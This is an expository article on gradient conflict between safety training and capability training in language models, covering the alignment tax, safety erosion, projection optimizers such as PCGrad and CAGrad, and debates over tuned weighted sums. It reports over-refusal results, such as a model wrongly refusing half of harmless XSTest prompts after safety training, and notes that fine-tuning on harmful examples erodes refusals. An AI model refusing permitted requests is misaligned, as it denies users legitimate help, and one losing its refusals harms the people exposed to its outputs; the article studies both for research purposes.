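# Gradient conflict between safety training and capability training in language models

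## What gradient conflict is, and what alignment training can lose

Gradient conflict is a measure of interference between two things that a neural network is learning. Training changes the network's parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine its output for a given input. Two objectives conflict when a small change to the parameters that improves one makes the other worse. The measure comes from research on networks that learn several tasks, and researchers now apply it to a practical problem with language models. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it worse at mathematics or translation, and training on mathematics can make a model that refused reliably refuse less often. Gradient conflict is one possible explanation for both effects.

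A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on some set of examples. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the desired text, so it is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. The gradient of a loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased. A training step moves the parameters a short distance against the gradient, from θ to θ − ηg, where θ is the vector of all parameters, g is the gradient, and η is the step size, or learning rate. Training repeats this step many times, usually computing a new gradient from a new batch of examples each time.

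Most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. Safety training comes afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example answers, such as a dangerous question followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model trains to score well with the reward model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used SFT and then RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of preference pairs directly in the language model's loss, without a separate reward model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits which parameters change by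 freezing the original weight matrices and training only small low-rank additions to them. All of these methods change the model through gradients, so the same arithmetic applies to each.

### The first-order rule

Write L_safe for the loss on safety examples, L_task for the loss on some capability such as solving mathematics problems, and g_safe and g_task for their gradients at the current parameters. For a small change Δθ in the parameters, the first-order Taylor expansion of the task loss is

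L_task(θ + Δθ) ≈ L_task(θ) + g_task · Δθ

where the dot is the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A step of size η down the safety loss is the change Δθ = −η g_safe. Substituting it gives

change in L_task ≈ −η (g_safe · g_task).

The terms this approximation leaves out shrink with the square of η, so for a small enough step, the sign of the inner product determines how the task loss changes. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and the task loss rises. If it is positive, the safety step also lowers the task loss. If it is zero, the gradients are orthogonal and the task loss does not change to first order.

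A model with two parameters illustrates the rule. Let g_safe = (3, 1), g_task = (−1, 2) and η = 0.1. The inner product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, so a safety update raises the task loss by about 0.1, while the safety loss falls by about 1.0 (0.1 times the squared length of g_safe, which is 10). The change to the first parameter raises the task loss by about 0.3, and the change to the second lowers it by about 0.2. An inner product over billions of parameters is the same kind of sum, so a value near zero may be the result of many positive and negative terms canceling.

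Researchers often report the cosine similarity instead, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of the two vectors and lies between −1 and 1. In the example it is −1/√50, or about −0.14, which corresponds to an angle of about 98 degrees, slightly past orthogonal. Dividing by the lengths makes measurements comparable across models, but it also removes information about how much the task loss would rise. If the safety gradient were ten times as long and pointed the same way, the cosine would still be −0.14, but the predicted rise in task loss would be 1.0 instead of 0.1.

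The rule is also symmetric. A step of 0.1 down the task loss moves the parameters by (0.1, −0.2), which raises the safety loss by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, the same amount as before. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines interference and transfer symmetrically. Two examples "interfere" when the inner product of their gradients is negative, so that learning either one unlearns the other, and "transfer" occurs when it is positive. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the same expression for samples, tasks or entire data distributions.

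Conflict does not mean that a model cannot learn both things. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, who defined gradients as conflicting when their cosine is negative, made the point themselves: conflicting gradients are not harmful on their own. Suppose the two-parameter model trains on both losses at once. The combined gradient is (2, 3), and a step of 0.1 against it lowers the safety loss by about 0.9 and the task loss by about 0.4. Both objectives improve, each by 0.1 less than it would have done alone. The case that worries developers of language models is the sequential one, in which the model trains on safety data with no task gradient present to pull it back. (Yu and colleagues' remedy, a form of gradient projection, removes from each update the component that opposes the other objective.)

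Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, apply the rule directly to safety training. They compare an update on reasoning and safety data together with an update on reasoning data alone. The reasoning performance lost in that single step is −η times the inner product of the safety and reasoning gradients, plus terms of order η². Extending this to a whole training run requires adding up many such products. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) does this to estimate how much one training example changed the loss on another, and it proposes checking each term by taking the step and comparing the measured change in loss with the estimate. The gradients change as the parameters move, at a rate given by the curvature of the loss, which limits how far the rule applies. A measurement made before training begins therefore covers only the first term of the sum.

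### Two directions of damage

Papers on this subject often use the single term "safety–capability trade-off" for two different events, which happen at different points in a model's lifecycle.

The alignment tax is the capability a model loses through safety or alignment training. Young (2026) observes in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* that researchers mostly use the term informally and measure it as a difference in benchmark scores. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define it as the score on a suite of general tests before safety training minus the score on the same suite afterwards. Under this definition the tax can be negative, which means that the model improved. Some definitions rule this out. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, defines the safety tax, another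 name for the same thing, as a sacrifice that fine-tuning on safety data will "inevitably" bring. That definition assumes a loss that only measurement can establish. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats the evidence as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that a loss is unavoidable.

Safety erosion is the opposite problem, in which a model that already refuses harmful requests is trained further on something else and loses some of its refusals. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) motivate the problem by stressing that the new data need not contain anything harmful. The usual measure is the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing (papers also call it the attack success rate or harmful score).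 For fine-tuning on users' data, *GradShield* (2026) averages a safety score over a set of harmful prompts and requires that average to stay above a threshold after fine-tuning while the model remains useful. Chen and colleagues instead use a safety gap, the amount by which the fine-tuned model's loss on the original alignment data exceeds the lowest loss achievable on that data.

At any one setting of the parameters, the first-order rule gives the same inner product for the alignment tax and for safety erosion, which may be why they are so easily confused. But safety training and later task training start from different parameters, use different data and move the parameters different distances, so a measurement that predicts one kind of damage could easily miss the other. A developer worried about the tax chooses the safety data and can change it, whereas erosion may come from a customer's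 dataset that the developer never selected.

Forgetting is a wider notion than either. It means losing an earlier-learned ability while training on a new objective, and it also happens in networks that have nothing to do with safety. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) treats the alignment tax as forgetting. Sun, Zhang and colleagues count interference between gradients as one important source of the tax, along with others such as the choice of data, the way a model calibrates its refusals, and the sensitivity of the benchmarks. The distinction matters because a score can fall while the knowledge behind it stays intact, as when a model refuses a question it could answer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small reasoning model, s1.1-7B, on XSTest, a set of prompts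 that includes harmless ones which look dangerous. Before safety training, the model wrongly refused none of the harmless prompts. After training on 1,000 short refusals, it wrongly refused 50.2 per cent of them. The first-order rule most directly addresses forgetting in the sense of a rising loss on old material, so predicting the tax also requires some link between loss and benchmark score.

Shallow compliance is safety behaviour that depends on the first few words of an answer, or on a small change to the model, and is easily lost. A model with shallow compliance may not have lost any safety behaviour yet, and can pass every safety test at the end of training. It would be useful to predict how easily further training or a clever prompt could later undo the behaviour.

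Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B on just ten examples, repeating the experiment with each of three safety datasets. The model's average score on three safety benchmarks rose from 38.3 to between 88.4 and 98.2, close to what about a thousand examples achieved. They interpret this as activating knowledge the model already had. The result shows that refusal can be installed quickly, but the experiment did not test whether it can be removed quickly. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* finds evidence, in particular models and settings, compatible with what it calls the shallow alignment hypothesis, that some kinds of training alter refusals more readily than they alter broader knowledge and reasoning. It finds no evidence that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

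### How large the tax is

The first reported losses were modest. Ouyang and colleagues used the phrase "alignment tax" for InstructGPT's regressions in reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation, which they greatly reduced by mixing in updates on pretraining text. Lin and colleagues later found that performance on translation and reading comprehension fell steadily as RLHF reward rose, while common-sense question answering improved before it declined.

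Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, can lose far more capability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-instruct on worked reasoning. They fine-tuned all of its parameters for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of thinking and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of thought. They tested capability on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). To test safety, they gave each model 1,000 harmful prompts, and an automatic moderator judged the answers. All scores are percentages.

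| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

The same table shows damage in both directions. Reasoning training raised the average score by almost 23 points but eroded safety, increasing the harmful-response rate from 16.7 to 60.4 per cent. Safety training with DirectRefusal then eliminated almost all harmful answers but lowered the reasoning score by 31 points, leaving it below its level before reasoning training. Using SafeChain instead removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered the score by 7 points.

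The 31-point loss is far too large to be noise. The 7-point loss is less certain, because AIME24 has only 30 problems and three of them account for nearly half of the drop in the average.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable in this two-stage pipeline, but their results on two other reasoning models of the same size look less uniform. With SafeChain, DeepSeek32B lost one point on GPQA, about two questions, while its harmful-response rate fell from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. LIMO32B lost eight points on GPQA with no gain in safety, as its harmful-response rate rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

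Huang and colleagues guessed that DeepSeek32B lost so little reasoning accuracy because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, which made the data a good fit. Xie and colleagues tested the same idea with s1.1-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on three safety datasets cut its average reasoning accuracy from 57.8 per cent to 18.5 (DirectRefusal), 40.7 (STAR-1) and 21.1 (R1-ACT). When the model rephrased the safety examples in its own words before training on them, accuracy fell to 48.7, 44.1 and 42.3 respectively, and average safety scores stayed above 96 per cent in every case. For DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, most of the lost accuracy was therefore due to the wording of the safety examples rather than to their safety content. For STAR-1, rephrasing recovered only 3.4 points.

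The alignment tax can also be small or even negative. Sun, Liu and colleagues compared several safety methods on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that averaged 73.35 on five general benchmarks before safety training. Afterwards its average ranged from 64.36 to 73.84, depending on the method, and their own method scored highest. A 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 45.94 and ended between 43.45 and 47.39. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports that after safety fine-tuning, four small models scored 9 to 14 points higher on a test of truthfulness, while their scores on the other four benchmarks moved by less than 4 points in either direction.

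Safety erosion is also inconsistent. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) examined models after ordinary fine-tuning on knowledge or reasoning data and found that refusal of harmful requests fell in some cases, while a measure of safety improved in others. One model refused every harmful prompt after fine-tuning, but its rate of refusing safe prompts rose from 2.8 to 15.6.

### Three questions for the evidence

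These scores show that training can destroy capability or safety, and that the amount lost depends heavily on the data and the model. They don't show whether gradient conflict causes the loss, because none of them measures gradients. Attributing the loss to gradient conflict would require answering three more questions.

To show that the safety and task gradients conflict, researchers have to compute both in actual language models and find that their inner product is negative by more than the chance variation between batches of examples.

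If removing the conflicting part of the safety update reduces the capability loss, conflict is a plausible cause of that loss. The comparison has to account for update size, because removing any component also makes the update smaller, and a smaller update might have caused less loss anyway.

The strongest version of the theory is that the size of the gradient conflict at the start of training predicts how much a particular dataset will damage a particular model. This is also the version a developer would find valuable. It could be false even if conflict is real and removing it helps. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, a useful forecast would have ranked DirectRefusal as more damaging than SafeChain, and identified DeepSeek32B as the model SafeChain would damage least, before any of the models were trained on either dataset.

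## Multi-task learning: does removing gradient conflict improve results?

The first tests of whether gradient conflict does harm came from multi-task learning, where one network trains on several tasks at once and shares most of its parameters among them. A driving network, for example, might label the objects in a street scene and estimate how far away each one is. Sharing parameters saves computation, and what the network learns from one task can help with another. But the shared network often ends up worse at some tasks than separate networks would be. Yu and colleagues attributed much of this to conflicting gradients, and their 2020 paper introduced PCGrad ("projecting conflicting gradients") to remove the conflict. By 2022 other researchers were reporting that PCGrad and similar methods did no better than a well-chosen weighted sum of the losses.

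### How PCGrad changes an update

At every training step, PCGrad computes a separate gradient for each task. It takes one task, i, and compares its gradient with those of the other tasks in random order. If the inner product g_i · g_j is zero or positive, PCGrad leaves g_i as it is. If the inner product is negative, PCGrad replaces g_i with

g_i − (g_i · g_j / ‖g_j‖²) g_j

where ‖g_j‖ is the length of g_j. The subtraction removes the part of g_i that lies along g_j, so what remains is orthogonal to g_j. The altered g_i then goes on to the comparison with the next task. After doing this for every task, PCGrad adds up the altered gradients and passes the total to the optimizer in place of the plain sum. With three or more tasks the order can matter, because a later projection may bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed.

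In the earlier two-parameter model, with g_safe = (3, 1) and g_task = (−1, 2), the inner product of the gradients is −1 and the squared length of g_task is 5. PCGrad therefore adds a fifth of g_task to g_safe, which gives (2.8, 1.4). The inner product of this vector with g_task is −2.8 + 2.8 = 0, so the safety step no longer raises the task loss to first order. The safety loss now falls 2 per cent more slowly, at a rate of 9.8 instead of 10.

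That 2 per cent is the square of the cosine similarity, and the same formula holds for any two conflicting gradients. Projection loses a quarter of the progress at a cosine of −0.5 and 81 per cent at −0.9. The harm it prevents is proportional to the cosine itself, so when the conflict is mild, projection prevents a small harm and loses even less progress.

PCGrad treats the task gradient the same way, turning (−1, 2) into (−0.7, 2.1). The two altered gradients add up to (2.1, 3.5), compared with (2, 3) for the plain sum. This new total equals 1.1 times g_safe plus 1.2 times g_task, so the shorter gradient gets a slightly larger boost. PCGrad's update is always a weighted sum of the original gradients, because each projection only adds a positive multiple of another task's gradient. It differs from training on a fixed weighted sum in that its weights can change at every step.

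### When conflict should hurt

Yu and colleagues expected conflict to do damage only when the gradients also differ greatly in size and the curvature is high, a combination they called the "tragic triad". The larger gradient then dominates the sum, so the update mostly follows one task. When curvature is high, the first-order rule overestimates how much the dominant task improves and underestimates how much the other task worsens. In their two-parameter example, the widely used optimizer Adam stalled at the bottom of a steep valley where all three conditions held.

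They also proved a theorem about a single step with two tasks. It gives conditions under which the summed loss after a PCGrad step is no higher than after an ordinary one. The cosine has to be at or below −Φ, where

Φ = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²).

Φ equals 1 when the gradients have the same length and approaches 0 as their lengths diverge. For the vectors above, Φ is about 0.94 and the cosine is only −0.14, so the condition fails. With a conflict that mild, one gradient would have to be about fourteen times as long as the other for the condition to hold.

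The theorem also requires high curvature along the update and a large step. The step size must be at least 2/L, and often larger, where L is the fastest rate at which the gradient of the summed loss can change. At 2/L, ordinary gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to lower the loss. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so PCGrad could still help when they aren't met, but the proof covers only training with very large steps.

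To see whether the conditions arise in practice, Yu and colleagues tracked the first 100 iterations of training on two simulated robot tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button. Curvature was high throughout. When the gradients conflicted, the condition on angle and length usually held until the PCGrad network began to solve the second task; after that, it held less often. The timing fits their explanation, though the evidence comes from one pair of tasks.

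### The case for special optimizers

Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad mainly on image recognition and robot control. They divided CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled photographs, into 20 tasks with 2,500 training images each. A single network trained with PCGrad classified 71 per cent of test images correctly, while separate networks for each task averaged 67.7 per cent. Adding PCGrad to an architecture that sends different tasks through different parts of the network raised accuracy from 74.7 to 77.5 per cent. On NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes with three tasks, PCGrad scored best on eight of nine measures.

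The largest gains came in reinforcement learning. Meta-World is a collection of simulated manipulation tasks for a robot arm, used in sets of 10 and 50. PCGrad solved all 10 tasks in the smaller set and about 70 per cent of the larger one, whereas an ordinary shared network solved fewer than half in each. Separate networks eventually did as well as PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger. Yu and colleagues also tested PCGrad's two effects separately. Changing only the length of the update worked much worse than the full method, and changing only its direction also fell short. This is the best evidence in their paper that PCGrad helps by changing the direction of the update as well as its length.

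The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) considers every weighted average of the task gradients and uses the shortest as its update. When two gradients conflict, this update lowers both losses at the same rate. In *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) proposed CAGrad, a compromise between MGDA and ordinary gradient descent. CAGrad starts from the average gradient g₀ and searches within a distance of c‖g₀‖ for the update that gives the least-improved task the largest improvement. Setting c to 0 gives ordinary gradient descent, and the method approaches MGDA as c grows.

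The table below applies each rule to the same two gradients, with a step size of 0.1 and c = 0.4. It uses averages instead of sums, so the ordinary and PCGrad updates are half as long as those given earlier.

| Method | Update | Weight on g_safe | Weight on g_task | Fall in safety loss | Fall in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | (1.00, 1.50) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| PCGrad | (1.05, 1.75) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
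| MGDA | (0.41, 1.65) | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| CAGrad | (0.68, 2.14) | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

PCGrad barely changes the balance between the tasks here, while MGDA and CAGrad shift it substantially toward the task with the smaller gradient. The methods also differ in where they stop. MGDA can stop at any point where no small step improves every task at once, and which point it reaches depends on the starting parameters. Liu and colleagues pointed out that PCGrad has the same weakness, and proved that CAGrad with c below 1 converges to a stationary point of the average loss, as ordinary gradient descent does.

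In their experiments on NYUv2, an ordinary shared network did 5.59 per cent worse on average than separate networks for the three tasks. The gap was 3.97 per cent with PCGrad, 1.38 per cent with MGDA and 0.20 per cent with CAGrad. On the Meta-World sets, CAGrad succeeded on 83 and 52 per cent of tasks, and PCGrad on 72 and 50 per cent. Those PCGrad results are well below the ones Yu and colleagues reported, but far above the 49 and 36 per cent of an ordinary shared network.

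These comparisons left out an obvious competitor, an ordinary network with tuned task weights. In their image experiments, Liu and colleagues weighted the task losses equally for every method. They tried nine values of c for CAGrad but did not search for better fixed weights for the ordinary network. If the special optimizers work by changing the task weights, such a search might have produced the same gains.

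### Tuned weighted sums

Scalarization means training on a fixed weighted sum of losses. With two tasks, the developer picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and minimizes wL₁ + (1 − w)L₂. Training with different weights produces a series of models, some better at one task and some at the other. The models that no other model beats on both tasks form an estimate of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which neither task can improve without the other getting worse. An optimizer that reduces interference should produce models beyond this estimated frontier.

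Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, ran this test on machine translation. They trained one model to translate English into both French and Chinese, using about 41 million sentence pairs for French and 26 million for Chinese. The two target languages differ greatly, and the team chose a small model of 120 million parameters so that the tasks would compete for capacity. Both conditions should favour the special optimizers. For scalarization, they trained 54 models, combining nine shares of French examples, from 10 to 90 per cent, with six learning rates. They tuned the learning rates of PCGrad, MGDA and several other methods over the same range.

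None of the special optimizers beat the scalarization frontier, and some fixed mixture of French and Chinese could match each model they produced. Unlike scalarization, these optimizers can change the task weights at every step. But when Xin and colleagues examined the weights that PCGrad, MGDA and two other methods implicitly used, they found that the weights hardly changed during training in most runs.

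Results were similar when German replaced Chinese. With Romanian, which had only 610,000 training pairs, scalarization with a mixture of about 30 to 70 gave the best test results on both languages at once. The special optimizers settled near equal weights and generalized significantly worse. They were also slow. Computing separate gradients for MGDA cut training speed from 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second. With roughly the same computation, Xin and colleagues could use scalarization to train a network four times as deep, and larger networks improved both translation tasks.

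They also tried to reproduce earlier results on images. On the CityScapes street scenes, weighted sums (scalarization) again formed the frontier, and the special optimizers fell well short of it. The loss for labelling objects was about ten times as large as the loss for estimating depth, and most of the best models gave labelling a weight below 0.2, so equal weighting was a poor baseline. On CelebA, where the network predicts 40 attributes of celebrities' faces, they tried 63 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). Test error was 9.23 per cent for scalarization, 9.35 for PCGrad and 9.53 for MGDA.

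Published CelebA results for the same method vary more between papers than the methods differ from each other. Across five papers, including the one by Xin and colleagues, the error ranged from 8.71 to 9.99 per cent for ordinary scalarization and from 8.69 to 10.01 per cent for PCGrad. Yu and colleagues had reported that PCGrad beat MGDA by 0.26 points on this benchmark. Repeating a run with different random seeds does not solve the problem. In the translation experiments, choosing the best of three widely spaced learning rates introduced six to seven times as much variation as changing the seed.

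A few months earlier, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) had reached a similar conclusion with an even simpler baseline, which weighted all the task losses equally and added standard regularization, such as weight decay and early stopping, to limit overfitting. This baseline matched or beat the special optimizers in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning, where PCGrad had its most impressive results. On some benchmarks the special optimizers took up to 35 times as long to train.

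The two teams disagree about the reason. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special optimizers act partly as regularizers. Xin and colleagues argue that these methods reach different points on the same trade-off curve, and that earlier studies didn't tune their baselines enough. Either explanation would account for higher scores even if there were no harmful conflict to remove.

Xin and colleagues concede that their search, which used 54 scalarization runs, takes too much compute for routine use. A method like PCGrad could therefore be useful if it found a good compromise in a handful of runs, even if it never passed the frontier. But that compromise may not be the one the developer needs. In their translation experiments, the ranking of PCGrad, GradNorm (a method that rebalances gradient sizes) and MGDA changed with the relative importance of French and Chinese.

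### Counting conflicts during training

If conflict causes the damage, networks with more of it should perform worse. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, measured the share of task pairs whose gradients had negative cosine similarity throughout training. Very frequent conflict was associated with poor performance, especially early in training, but the relationship disappeared at lower levels of conflict. On CelebA, conflicts became more common toward the end of training while the loss kept falling, with or without PCGrad.

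The counts also depended heavily on training settings. Changing the learning rate altered the share of conflicts far more than changing the network's size did, yet network size strongly affected whether tasks helped or hurt each other. A conflict count from one training run may therefore reflect the learning rate as much as the tasks. DomainNet, a set of images in six styles, gave the theory some support, because its quick line drawings stood out both for their pattern of conflicts and for their effect on performance in joint training.

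Royer and colleagues also compared optimizers on DomainNet. With a small network, equal weights gave an average accuracy of 46.8 per cent, and an automated search for better weights raised it to 48.0. PCGrad and CAGrad both scored 42.8, but Royer and colleagues cautioned that these methods were not designed for a single task across several image styles. On CelebA, which is the kind of problem they were designed for, all the methods scored within about a tenth of a point of each other.

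### Why projection can change so little

Noise may explain some of these null results. PCGrad's formula is meant for exact gradients, but in training it is applied to noisy estimates from small batches. *Careful with that Scalpel* (Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a method that projects the gradient of an auxiliary loss to be orthogonal to the gradient of the main loss. When the noise is much larger than the gradient itself, the projection on average multiplies the auxiliary gradient by 1 − 1/p, where p is the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, it removes only a billionth of the gradient, because a mostly random vector in so many dimensions is nearly orthogonal to almost any other. The method is then almost the same as taking a weighted sum of the two gradients.

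Their solution, Bloop, projects against a running average of recent main-loss gradients, which is much less noisy than the latest batch's gradient. They trained a 12-layer language model on 30 million examples of general web text as the main objective and 20,000 examples from a higher-quality collection as the auxiliary one. They varied the weight on the auxiliary loss for every method and compared the resulting frontiers. PCGrad performed almost exactly like the weighted sum. Bloop achieved a clearly better frontier, both here and on English-to-German translation. Its advantage vanished when the running average was so short that it mostly reflected the latest batch, which fits the noise explanation.

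This is the strongest result in favour of projection, because projection beat a weighted sum whose weights the researchers had varied. The comparison is limited, however, because Hsieh and colleagues kept the optimizer settings that worked best for the main loss alone, and Xin and colleagues had shown how much the learning rate can change such comparisons. In another experiment, on two image datasets, Bloop did no better than the other methods.

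### What a weighted sum cannot reach

There is also a mathematical argument for special optimizers. When every loss is convex (bowl-shaped), scalarization can reach any point on the Pareto frontier with the right weights, but the losses of neural networks are not convex. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proved that even in a very simple network, scalarization can miss some of the best compromises whatever weights it uses.

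Hu and colleagues studied a two-layer linear network in which k tasks share a first layer of width q and each task has its own output. If q is at least k, the network can fit every task as well as a linear model can. There is then no trade-off, and the frontier is a single point that minimizing a weighted sum of the task losses reaches with any positive weights. If q is smaller than k, the tasks compete for the shared layer's limited capacity. For the two extreme cases, q = 1 and q = k − 1, they found that the set of achievable results consists of many curved surfaces joined together. A balanced compromise can lie where several surfaces meet, but minimizing a weighted sum moves away from that point along one of the surfaces and ends up favouring a subset of the tasks.

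For q = 1, they also showed that scalarization can reach the whole frontier if and only if the signs of the tasks' best linear predictions can be chosen so that no pair is negatively correlated. For predictions drawn at random, the chance that such a choice exists shrinks very quickly as the number of tasks grows. Three tasks whose predictions all correlate negatively with one another fail this condition, because reversing one of them fixes two of the pairs and leaves the third negative.

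Hu and colleagues showed the failure on real data by setting q = 1 and predicting the forces at three joints of a robot arm. The solutions from 100,000 random sets of weights clustered at the edges of the frontier, where one or two tasks did well at the expense of the others, while MGDA found balanced solutions in the middle.

The result refutes any claim that scalarization is always sufficient, but it has limited force for safety training. With only two tasks, the sign condition always holds, because reversing one prediction removes a negative correlation. In this model, a developer balancing one safety loss against one capability loss could therefore reach every best compromise by adjusting a single weight. Real language models are nonlinear, and their two-task frontiers might have gaps for other reasons, but the theorem does not show that they do. It also does not show that PCGrad would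 reach the points that scalarization misses. Hu and colleagues say that they are not trying to refute the experiments of Xin and colleagues, and they endorse no particular optimizer. They also describe filling the gaps by training two networks with scalarization and choosing between them at random for each input, which puts the average losses on the straight line between those of the two networks.

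### Tests on large language models

The image networks and small translation models in this debate differ greatly from current language models. In larger models, conflict between ordinary pretraining tasks seems to be uncommon. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on text in six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on English text from six sources. The cosine between the gradients of different languages seldom fell below −0.1, a level at which projection removes only 1 per cent of an update's progress. The cosine between the gradients of the English sources was mostly positive. PCGrad performed about as well as ordinary mixing because there was rarely anything to project.

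The mixture of data still had a large effect on final performance, even in models with almost no gradient conflict. Li and colleagues' method adjusts the share of each source during training according to the size and noisiness of its gradients. In the larger model, trained on English and Hindi, the method improved average accuracy on later tests by 7.1 per cent and reached the baseline's accuracy 1.9 times as fast.

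Reinforcement learning on several kinds of problem produces more conflict. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that gradients from different domains often conflict when reasoning models train on a mixture, and that the conflict varies widely between parts of the network. It therefore applies PCGrad to each module separately, so that agreement in one module cannot cancel out conflict in another.

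A positive cosine between two tasks' gradients may not mean that the tasks can be trained together without conflict. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) analyzes a model in which the gradients of all answers share a common direction. Supervised fine-tuning averages these gradients, which preserves the shared direction and keeps the cosine between tasks above a positive minimum. The reinforcement learning method scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, so the scores add up to zero, the shared direction cancels, and the cosine has no such minimum. Yet the paper associates conflict with supervised fine-tuning, as its title indicates.

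*UniSTEM* (2026), which describes a specialized model that interprets and generates electron-microscope images, offers the most direct comparison of measured conflict with final performance. It compares a model trained on four image-understanding tasks with an expert model trained on the first task alone. On that task, the shared model's final score was 0.184, against 0.246 for the expert, which is 25 per cent lower under the stricter of two scoring rules. Under the looser rule it was 11 per cent lower. *UniSTEM* also measured the gradients of all four tasks at several checkpoints, averaging over 30 batches per task. It found no statistically significant conflict with the first task at any of the four checkpoints after task mixing began. Performance on the first task fell and later recovered as the training mixture changed, particularly how often the model saw old examples of that task again.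 The shared model therefore scored lower than the expert without any significant measured conflict, although the measurements could have missed conflict between checkpoints.

None of these language-model studies shows that final performance varies with the amount of conflict measured. The evidence for a link is better in chemistry. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) covers 105 tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic. It reports a correlation of 0.71 between the similarity of two tasks' gradients and the benefit of training on them together, enough to account for about half of the variation. But the method worked only when the tasks' training examples overlapped by at least about 30 per cent. Below that, differences between the examples obscure the relationship between the tasks. Safety data and capability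 data usually have almost no prompts in common, so this analysis implies that comparing their gradients will be unreliable.

### The standard for safety studies

A projection method's success in safety training is evidence about gradient conflict only if the method beats a tuned weighted sum of the safety and capability losses. Beating plain safety training isn't enough, because plain safety training gives the capability loss a weight of zero. Almost any method that brings capability data back into training should help, as mixing in pretraining text did for InstructGPT. If the projection method computes a fresh gradient on both kinds of data at every step, the weighted sum needs no extra data.

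For a fair test, researchers would vary the share of safety data, tune the learning rate for both methods, give them the same amount of computation, and check whether projection achieves better safety than any of the mixtures at the same capability. The same test would work for PCGrad applied to selected attention heads in safety training, and for SafeGrad, which uses projection to protect safety during later fine-tuning. If projection only finds a good mixture with less searching, developers may still want to use it, but this would not show that conflict had caused the lost capability.

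## Measured conflict between safety and task gradients in language models

Projection removes something only if the safety and task gradients conflict. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) published the clearest measurement of this conflict so far in *SafeGrad*. They studied how safety erodes when a company fine-tunes an already safe model on a customer's data. They replaced a varying share of that data with harmful examples, which pair a dangerous request with an answer that complies. They then compared the gradient on this mixture with the gradient on a small set of trusted safety examples, typically dangerous requests with refusals. Their standard setup used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-3-4B-IT, a 4-billion-parameter model, with 1,000 customer examples. The ordinary task was to judge whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion.

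| Harmful share of customer data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between customer-task and safety gradients | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

Without harmful data, the safety and task gradients are slightly aligned. They conflict when harmful data is included, and the conflict grows with its share. Even at its strongest, the conflict corresponds to an angle of only 99 degrees, and projecting away a conflict of that size reduces the task's progress by 2.6 per cent.

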